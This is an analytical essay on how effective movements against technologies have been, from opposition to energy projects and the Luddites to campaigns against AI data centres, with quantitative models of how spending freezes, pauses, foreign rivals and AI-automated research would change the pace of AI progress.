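Researchers can trace how a company reached its decision, as Weber, Rao and Thomas did with German drug companies. Surveys of developers can cover more companies in less depth. Inside Climate News' *Community Opposition and Grid Challenges Slow the Pace of Renewable Efforts* describes a survey of 123 wind and solar developers from 62 companies by Berkeley Lab, an American government laboratory. The developers said opposition had become more common and more expensive to deal with than five years earlier. Their unrecoverable costs averaged about $2 million per cancelled solar project and $7.5 million per cancelled wind project.

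Companies' explanations aren't always reliable. A developer may blame the neighbours for a project that was never going to make money, or deny that protest mattered to avoid encouraging more. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) gives an ambiguous example from SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment cancelled in 2012. More than 50 organisations had signed a letter against it, but its lead scientist cited a conflict of interest over a patent application. Board minutes or loan documents from before the decision would be better evidence than a statement made afterwards.

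Even complete records would omit projects that nobody dared to propose. *How NEPA will tax clean energy*, from the Institute for Progress, argues that the uncertainty of American environmental reviews has created an "invisible graveyard" of such projects. A count of cancellations may therefore understate the effect of a movement that frightens developers away.

### The trouble with collecting successes

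AI Impacts lists technologies that people had a strong incentive to pursue but didn't. By October 2023 it had investigated three cases and named eleven other plausible ones it hadn't investigated, including fracking, airships and the use of nuclear explosives in construction. Such a list can show that people sometimes turn down valuable technologies, but not how often, because it leaves out the technologies that went ahead. Robert Bryce, an energy writer critical of renewable power, keeps a similar tally of rejected wind, solar and battery projects, which doesn't show what share of projects communities reject.

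Studying only successes can also lead to the wrong lessons. Suppose 100 movements each oppose a different technology, and 10 succeed in restraining it. Of those 10, 8 had a trigger event, as did 72 of the 90 that failed. The rate is 80 percent in both groups, so knowing whether a movement had a trigger event doesn't help predict whether it succeeded. But a researcher who studied only the 10 successes would see that most had a trigger event, and might conclude that trigger events are important.

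In *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, McAdam argues that scholars of social movements mostly study famous ones, which makes movements seem more common than they are and hides what makes them emerge. He calls this mistake "selection on the dependent variable" and thinks it pervades his field. He recommends starting with communities that have a reason to protest, whether or not they protest.

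### How often people object, and how often they win

McAdam and Hilary Boudet studied 20 American communities where companies had proposed large energy projects. Stokes and her colleagues started with wind farms and searched nearly 36,000 news articles for opposition to them. *Environmental Litigation on Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, a Stanford University study, covers projects that needed a federal environmental impact statement, so it includes some that nobody opposed.

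Other researchers started with projects that were already contested. *Movements shaping climate futures* (Temper et al., 2020) mapped protests against fossil fuel and low-carbon energy projects. Scheidel and colleagues used the Environmental Justice Atlas, a database that academics and activists compile. *Sources of opposition to renewable energy projects in the United States* (Susskind et al., 2022) examined projects that were delayed or blocked.

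| Source | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| McAdam | 20 communities facing risky energy projects | 1 produced an opposition movement |
| Stokes and colleagues | 1,184 American and 231 Canadian wind projects, 2000–2016 | 17% and 18% met opposition |
| *Environmental Litigation on Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* | Projects needing an environmental impact statement | 28% faced lawsuits before construction |
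| Temper | 649 energy projects that met resistance | Over a quarter cancelled, suspended or delayed |
| Scheidel and colleagues | 2,743 environmental conflicts | 11% of projects cancelled |
| Susskind and colleagues | 53 renewable energy projects in difficulty | Nearly half cancelled |

Projects had to be in trouble to enter the sample in Susskind's study, so it is unsurprising that half were cancelled. That rate doesn't show that opponents stop half of all the projects they fight.

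The 20 communities in McAdam and Boudet's study held 28 protests, 24 of them in the same community. Nobody was arrested or hurt. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project as a source of jobs. A federal agency had publicly identified serious environmental risks in all 20, so protest should have been more likely there than in an average town. But the sample is small, and one movement in 20 communities is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from well below 1 percent to about 25 percent.

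Milder opposition still affected what happened to the projects. In *Does Opposition Matter?* (2012), a chapter of their book *Putting Social Movements in their Place*, McAdam and Boudet report that a community's failure to mobilise was enough to explain why regulators approved a project. Mobilisation contributed to rejections but could not cause one by itself. It had the least to do with whether the company built the project, which depended mostly on the energy market at the time. If regulators approve a plant over residents' objections and the company then drops it because of the market, a count of unbuilt plants would wrongly credit the residents with stopping it.

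The wind study has the opposite problem, because its American data came mostly from projects close to completion. Stokes and her colleagues checked another source and found 25 opposed projects that their data had missed, all but one of which had been cancelled. If the original 197 opposed projects all went ahead, the cancellation rate among the 222 would be about 11 percent. That happens to match Scheidel's rate, but the data could be missing more projects.

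If 17 percent of projects meet opposition and 11 percent of those are cancelled, opponents stop at most about 2 percent of all projects. Using Temper's broader measure, which includes delays, raises this to at least 4 percent. These estimates are rough because they combine samples that aren't really comparable. Scheidel and colleagues call theirs a "large convenience sample" and warn that it doesn't represent the world's conflicts. Opposition to wind farms also grew during the period Stokes studied, and opposition to American data centres in 2026 seems much more widespread than either figure suggests.

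Such opposition doesn't require many people. In news reports that gave a number, the median wind protest had 23 people in the United States and 34 in Canada. Tactics may matter more than turnout. Scheidel and colleagues found that about 27 percent of projects were cancelled where opponents started early, used at least ten kinds of protest and combined lawsuits with formal objections to the environmental assessment. Only 101 cases met all these conditions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 18 to 35 percent. Groups that can do all this also tend to have money, expertise and allies, which may explain some of their success.

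None of these studies gives a success rate for movements against whole technologies. Calculating one would require a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1972 to 1995, published hundreds of reports on technologies that legislators were worried or hopeful about. A researcher could take every technology in those reports, find out which ones attracted organised opposition, and see what became of them, but nobody appears to have done so.

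### Campaigns that failed or won little

The Luddites were English textile workers who, between 1811 and 1816, destroyed machines they blamed for lower wages and lost jobs. The government sent thousands of soldiers, made machine-breaking punishable by death and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. In Yorkshire, the Luddites had attacked machines that finished woollen cloth. According to figures cited in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the number of mechanical shears there rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. Factory owners might have installed the shears even faster without the attacks, but if so, the delay was too short to save the workers' trade.

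The farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in southern England in 1830 seem to have achieved more than the better-known Luddites. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the same scale for years. Winter labour was cheap, so the machines had saved many farmers little money, and giving them up cost those farmers less than it would have cost Yorkshire factory owners to give up theirs.

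A more recent campaign has made slow progress against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began in 2013, and countries have discussed the weapons at the United Nations since 2014. The main talks require consensus, so a few military powers can block a treaty. In December 2024, the General Assembly passed a resolution on the weapons by 166 votes to three, but there was still no binding ban at the end of 2025. By then, armies in Ukraine had begun using drones that can steer themselves to a target after losing contact with the operator.

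Google employees succeeded more quickly. Thousands protested in 2018 against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons. A study that ended in 2019 would have counted the protest as a clear victory, but Google dropped that promise in February 2025.

### How far to trust the surveys of past cases

Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* is one of the few attempts to put numbers on what protest contributed to restraining technologies. For each case, it estimates

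influence = probability of the outcome with protests − probability without them

Harrison estimates that protests raised the probability of SCoPEx's cancellation by 30–60 percentage points, of Germany's nuclear phase-out by 10–30, and of Europe's halt to GM approvals by 30–50. The EU approved no new GM products for about five and a half years, so multiplying that period by 30–50% gives an expected 1.7 to 2.8 years of delay from the protests. This assumes that without protests there would have been either a halt of the same length or none.

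Harrison acknowledges that the ranges are personal judgements based on two to four hours of research per case. The quick research led to some mistakes. The essay dates the Saami Council's letter about SCoPEx to 2022 instead of 2021, and says Italy never introduced nuclear power, though the country had several plants before the 1987 referendum.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem than these errors. Harrison looked for technologies where protest might have made a difference, so campaigns that plainly achieved nothing were unlikely to be included. The survey can still support its main claim, that protesters have sometimes beaten powerful commercial and strategic interests, but not the general lesson that "warning shots" matter, because it doesn't examine how many failed movements also had them.

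AI Impacts investigated its three main cases more thoroughly, and its definition of a resisted temptation excludes technologies that weren't worth pursuing. But its estimates of the value given up often span a factor of ten. It also looked for restraint of any kind, so its plausible cases include dietary rules, which exist in most human cultures without any movement against a technology. Both projects are useful for finding mechanisms to study, but they don't help much in estimating the chance that a campaign to slow AI will succeed.

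### Signs that a constraint is near

A movement's effect on a technology is easier to estimate afterwards, but investors and campaigners would like to know sooner. Past cases suggest some things to watch:

- **Binding rules on projects that somebody wants to build.** A ban in a town with no spare electricity changes nothing. Legislators' plans are public months in advance, but most bills fail, so a bill is a much weaker sign than a law.
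- **Cancelled orders, or no new ones.** American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975. Anyone watching orders could have seen the industry's decline several years before Three Mile Island, while dozens of reactors were still under construction.
- **Higher financing costs than for similar projects.** Lenders think about risks years ahead, so this can be an early sign. A general rise in interest rates doesn't count, and lenders may also be worried about weak demand.
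- **Support from rival parties.** Germany's nuclear phase-out lasted once Merkel's party backed it as well as the Greens and Social Democrats. Votes and polls can reveal such support early.
- **Little displacement.** If construction falls in restricted places and doesn't rise elsewhere, the threshold has probably been crossed. This is visible only afterwards, though one can check in advance how many other suitable sites exist.

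Several of these signs together are better evidence than any one alone. The nuclear freeze campaign, for example, won referendums in nine states and a resolution in the House of Representatives, but these did not bind the government, and the arms industry kept its orders.

Observers of GM food would have had only a little warning. None of the signs was present in early 1996, and the first national bans came in 1997, less than two years before the EU halted new approvals. Kuran's work suggests that the initial jump in opposition would have been even harder to predict, because people's willingness to join is partly hidden.

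The list has the same weakness as the surveys, since it comes mostly from well-known cases. To test it, researchers would need to count how often the same signs appeared in campaigns that failed. American data centres offer a chance to do better, because forecasters could publish how much capacity they expect each state to add under its existing rules before the new governors take office in January 2027. Construction could still differ from those forecasts for reasons unrelated to the movement, but nobody could adjust the counterfactual after seeing the result.

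## How much restraint would offset progress in hardware and algorithms

If chips and algorithms improve quickly enough, a movement could block much data-centre construction and AI would still improve nearly as fast as before.

### Spending, chips and algorithms

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) that the computation used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with a range of 4 to 6. The cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the price-performance of AI chips has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying these gives 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2, close to the measured growth in computation.

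Algorithmic progress is harder to measure, because researchers have to infer it from whatever improvement extra computation doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates ranging from 1.5 to 10 times a year. At a middling estimate of 3, each year a developer needs a third as much computation to reach the same level. Researchers also disagree about what counts as the same level. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that older studies often judged models by how well they predicted text, which misses later improvements such as training models to reason.

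Spending contributes about 46 percent of the growth in effective compute, algorithms 40 percent and hardware 14 percent. These shares compare the logarithms of the annual growth factors, because the factors multiply and their logarithms add. The logarithms are 1.25 for spending (ln 3.5), 1.10 for algorithms (ln 3) and 0.40 for hardware (ln 1.49). If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, spending contributes only 32 percent.

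Most restrictions directly affect only one of the three:

| Restriction | What it slows | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium | Spending on new computation | Better chips and algorithms |
| Limits on chip manufacturing | Supply and price-performance of hardware | Better algorithms, use of existing chips |
| Cap on the size of a training run | Computation per model | Experiments and smaller runs |
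| Limits on publishing algorithms, or researchers refusing to work | Algorithms | Spending and better chips |
| Ban on selling new models | Spending, through lost revenue | All three, while investors keep paying |

A cap on training runs leaves more room for progress than it seems to. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024, and experiments used the rest. PauseAI's demands cover all three drivers, but the restrictions American opponents have won so far mostly affect spending.

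### Why slower computing could mean slower algorithms

Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments on chips, so a shortage of chips might slow algorithms too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what this would mean for time horizons. In their model, an AI system's time horizon H depends on effective compute, with C as training computation and A as the gain from algorithms:

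H = F(A × C)

Let r stand for a growth rate, measured as a logarithm, so that something that quadruples every year has r = ln 4. Let s be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 percent. Then

r(H) = s × (r(A) + r(C))

The next step is to say where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard formula from the economics of innovation, with E as the computation spent on experiments and k as a constant:

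yearly improvement in A = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms:

r(A) = k × E^λ / A^β

If E stopped growing, A would still rise, so the fraction would shrink and progress would slow. The growth rate stays steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires λ × r(E) = β × r(A). Algorithms then improve at a rate of (λ/β) × r(E).

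Finally, suppose that developers keep dividing their computation between training and experiments in the same proportions, so that both grow at the same rate as the total. Substituting this into the equation for the horizon gives

r(H) = s × (1 + λ/β) × r(total compute)

Time horizons and computation both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, which implies that s was constant. If s stays constant, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of computation. Halving the growth rate of computation, so that it doubles each year instead of quadrupling, would then halve the growth rate of time horizons.

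Whitfill and colleagues put s at about 0.454 and λ/β at 0.95, the latter based on an estimate for OpenAI. If computation quadruples every year, these values imply that horizons double about every 6.8 months, close to the seven months that METR measured for 2019 to 2025. With human researchers added to the model, halving the growth of computation still reduces the growth of horizons by about 45 percent, compared with 50 percent without them.

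The model's biggest assumption is that chips, not researchers, limit the discovery of algorithms. This rules out a future in which AI systems do the research and improve algorithms ever faster without more chips.

### The test and the forecast

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether s is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in one family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of computation. If s is constant, a graph of horizon against computation on logarithmic axes should therefore be a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both. The researchers measured the horizons of the Llama models directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the rest from benchmark scores.

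A single slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation across 30 data points, after allowing each group its own starting level. The line flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta had trained models of every size on the same amount of text. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 94.9 percent. With a slope of 0.454, ten times the computation makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

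The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude, but two families are a small sample, and the researchers don't call it decisive. The same data imply that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 37.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which the growth of computation slows from about 2028. An AI system that completes a one-month task half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes it 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than if the trend continued. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If returns to computation are also diminishing, as the flattened line may indicate, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

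OpenAI's spending plans have grown since then. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the company's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI also expected its data-centre capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027. The slowdown may therefore come later or be milder than Whitfill and colleagues assumed.

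Their dates already look too late. The charts published by Globaia show that horizons have doubled every 129 days since 2023 and reached about 17 hours in April 2026, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If that pace continued, horizons would reach a working month, or about 167 hours, in mid-2027.

The faster pace also weakens the model, which assumes steady growth. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which began to appear in September 2024, improved two to three times as fast as other models. This shows that horizons can grow faster without faster growth in the computation that earlier studies counted. Chips may still matter, because developers were also using more computation to run models and to train them by trial and error.

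### What a spending freeze would do

Suppose developers' computation quadruples each year and horizons double every 4 months. Hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4 of the annual growth in computation, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate, and higher spending accounts for a factor of about 2.9. If a movement then wins a freeze on spending, computation grows by a factor of only 1.4 each year.

If algorithmic progress depends on computation, as in the Whitfill model, the growth rate of horizons falls to

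ln 1.4 / ln 4 ≈ 24 percent of its former level

and horizons double about every 16 months. If algorithms instead improve 3 times a year whatever happens to computation, the growth rate falls to

ln (1.4 × 3) / ln (4 × 3) = ln 4.2 / ln 12 ≈ 58 percent

and horizons double about every 7 months. A three-year freeze would delay AI by about two years and three months in the first case, but by only 15 months in the second.

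The same method gives the effect of milder and harsher restrictions:

| Yearly change in spending | Doubling time if algorithms depend on computation | Doubling time if algorithms improve regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.9 times (no restriction) | 4 months | 4 months |
| Grows 1.4 times | 8 months | 5.5 months |
| Stays the same | 16 months | 7 months |
| Falls by 29% | Growth eventually stops | 9 months |
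| Falls by 76% | Growth eventually stops | Growth stops |

Spending has to fall by 29 percent every year to offset better hardware. To offset better algorithms as well, if they keep improving despite the cuts, it has to fall by 76 percent every year, leaving it at about 6 percent of its starting level after two years. No democracy has imposed anything like this on an industry of comparable size in peacetime. Slowing AI is a much more modest aim, because growth in spending is the largest single driver of progress and a movement only has to reduce that growth.

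The truth is probably between the two columns. Developers use most of their research computation for experiments, which suggests that they need that much, but people can also find improvements by thinking harder about the experiments they are able to run.

### Blocking a quarter of one year's new capacity

Local opposition blocks particular data centres rather than freezing budgets. Suppose that developers have 1 unit of capacity and would have 4 a year later, so they plan to add 3. Opponents block a quarter of the new capacity, and nobody builds it elsewhere. Developers end the year with 3.25 units, and the delay is

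ln (4 / 3.25) / ln 4 ≈ 0.15 years

or about 55 days. This is generous to the movement. Even a complete halt in Texas, which has 22.8 percent of planned American capacity, would block less than a quarter of the total, because developers also build in other countries.

The delay could shrink afterwards. If developers still add the 12 units they had planned for the second year, they finish with 15.25 instead of 16, and the delay falls to less than two weeks. A single win, even a large one, therefore does little to slow a technology that grows this fast.

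A cut repeated every year has a much larger effect than a single cut, because each year's growth starts from a smaller base. Capacity then grows by a factor of 3.25 a year instead of 4. If algorithmic progress depends on computation, AI advances at 85 percent of its former pace, and after five years it is nine months behind where it would have been. To sustain such cuts, the rules that stop construction have to outlast the elections and news coverage that produced them, but most local moratoria last a year or less.

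To halve the pace, opponents would have to block two-thirds of new capacity every year, or about 95 percent if algorithms keep improving regardless. They would have to block even more if developers rebuilt some of the blocked capacity elsewhere. If developers rebuilt half of it, capacity would still multiply by 2.5 each year even if opponents blocked every project, which would sustain 66 percent of the former pace.

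However, restrictions could also reduce spending indirectly. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI better. They argue that if more computation remains important, even minor obstacles to releasing models would slow revenue and further growth. If investors expected a cut every year, they might withhold more money than the blocked data centres would have cost.

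### Chips that already exist

Freezing construction spending at its current level would take time to affect companies that own their chips. If capacity quadrupled last year, three-quarters of today's capacity is less than a year old. Spending the same amount again, on chips with 1.4 times the price-performance, would roughly double total capacity in the first year. Capacity would grow about 1.7 times in the second year and 1.6 times in the third, with the growth rate gradually approaching 1.4. A freeze on its own budget would affect a company that rents its computation sooner, because it pays for all of its capacity again every year.

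Leading developers could also take over chips from other users. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computation used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent. If no one built another AI chip, these two could increase their computation five to nearly seven times by renting everyone else's chips, enough to keep quadrupling it each year for 14 to 16 months. They could never get all of those chips, because Google and Meta need theirs for search, advertising and their own models, but they could outbid many smaller users.

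This reserve is shrinking. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies quadruple their computation each year while the world's supply triples, so their share doubles to about 40 percent in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. At 40 percent, the remaining chips would let them keep quadrupling for eight months, and at 80 percent for two. The same ban on construction would therefore affect the leading developers sooner if it began in 2029 than if it began in 2026.

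By then their growth might be slowing anyway. Total investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the supply, continued quadrupling would require investment to more than double annually. Epoch AI also expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. A movement that won restrictions in 2028 could easily take credit for a slowdown that would have happened even without them.

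### What happens when a pause ends

The size of an overhang depends on what companies may still do during the pause. Suppose a law forbids new frontier training runs for a year but permits construction and experiments. When it expires, developers will have as many chips as they would have had without the pause, and nearly the same algorithms. If the first new model takes three months to train, it will be about as capable as if the pause had never happened.

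The lasting delay is then close to zero, and progress arrives in one jump. In the example, horizons lengthen eightfold in a year, so the first model after the pause would have more than 13 times the horizon of the last model before it. Regulators and employers would have no intermediate models to learn from. Supporters of a pause can reply that researchers would gain a year to work on safety, which is valuable if they can make progress with existing models.

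Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining until January could have a similarly small lasting effect on its models if its data centres keep growing in the meantime. But its capabilities research does lose the staff it moved to safety work, at least until they move back.

A pause leaves much less overhang if it also stops data centre construction. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so companies couldn't catch up immediately by spending the money they had saved over a year. They could still return with better algorithms and chip designs.

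Algorithms can also create a hidden overhang if they work well only on a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which T is training computation:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose algorithms (A) and computation (T) both start at 1, and computation is then frozen for two years while researchers raise A to 9. Capability stays at 1, because the better algorithms need more computation than anyone has. When the freeze ends and computation quadruples, capability jumps to min(9, 4) × 4 = 16. Without the research, it would have risen only to 4. A freeze on computation could therefore seem completely effective while researchers developed algorithms that would increase capability once it ended.

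There is some evidence for a weaker version of this. In one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithms for the first stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. This may be because researchers expected to have more chips every year, and so looked for algorithms that suit large models. During a long freeze they would probably look for algorithms that suit the chips they had, which would make the freeze less effective but also make the jump afterwards smaller.

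### Development in other countries

If only one country slows down, its lead over its nearest rival limits the delay. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of their closest foreign competitor and slow to half speed, while the competitor continues at full speed. After 16 months the competitor catches up and takes the lead. From then on, the most advanced AI in the world is eight months behind where it would have been, however much longer the American restrictions last.

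The six forecasters of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development, think China could quickly catch up with a highly advanced American system. According to Globaia's summary of their November 2026 forecast, China would probably be able to steal the method for training the system and could then build its own within a few months. If so, slowing American companies alone might delay the technology by only a few months.

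The limit is looser if the rival's progress depends on the leader's. A competitor that copies American methods has less to copy when American companies slow down, and a stolen method helps little without enough chips to run it. Restricting the worldwide supply of advanced chips would slow both countries, which a moratorium in Virginia or Texas cannot do.

### When AI does the research

Everything so far assumes that people do most of the research. If AI systems took over, limiting the number of chips might no longer stop progress from speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration "self-sustaining" if AI progress keeps getting faster without any growth in chips, staff or other outside inputs. Their test multiplies three numbers:

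return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points gained from better algorithms > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. The return to research is set at 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. A 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms raises the score by about 6.5 points. The acceleration therefore sustains itself if each additional point makes research at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive.

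The estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Since then, Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.56, so each improvement leads to a smaller one, as in a movement whose loop gain is below 1.

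The authors think the fourfold figure is an overestimate, but that the benefit per point is rising. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, called the calculation very loose and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Whitfill also led the work on the earlier model, which excluded that possibility by assumption.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused this. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent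 of the current acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

That is the best available evidence against relying on the Whitfill model. If AI can double the pace of progress without faster growth in training computation, horizons are not simply proportional to computation. But AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computation used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A shortage of chips would force companies to choose between running these systems, conducting experiments and serving customers.

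METR's figure is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

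The same employees who told METR about their work said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with a previous model a few months earlier. The 15 percent condition requires that doubling to come from an improvement of no more than about 4.5 points. Anthropic's models have been gaining about 29 points a year on the company's own version of the index, so they gain 4.5 points in about eight weeks. The doubling took a few months, so by this rough test the loop was probably still too weak to sustain itself, but not by a wide margin. A separate METR report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in July.

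Even below the threshold, faster research makes restraint harder. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, opponents would have to block about two-thirds of new capacity every year to return progress to its earlier pace. This estimate assumes that algorithmic progress depends on computation. Limits on using new models for research would act more directly on the feedback loop between AI and research. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, so the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei recommends would keep its researchers at least one model behind for much of the time.

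Restrictions on construction may also come too late. Since a large data centre takes about two years to build, a moratorium on new permits in January 2027 would mostly affect capacity due in 2029. After METR's assessment, all six AI Futures forecasters expected an AI system that could match the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They call their analysis highly preliminary. Writers at Scheme argue that the jump at Anthropic could have come from one larger training run. If AI speeds up research by only 1.2 to 1.5 times, they expect superintelligence around 2030. By then, a moratorium that began in 2027 and stayed in force would have blocked at least a year of new capacity.
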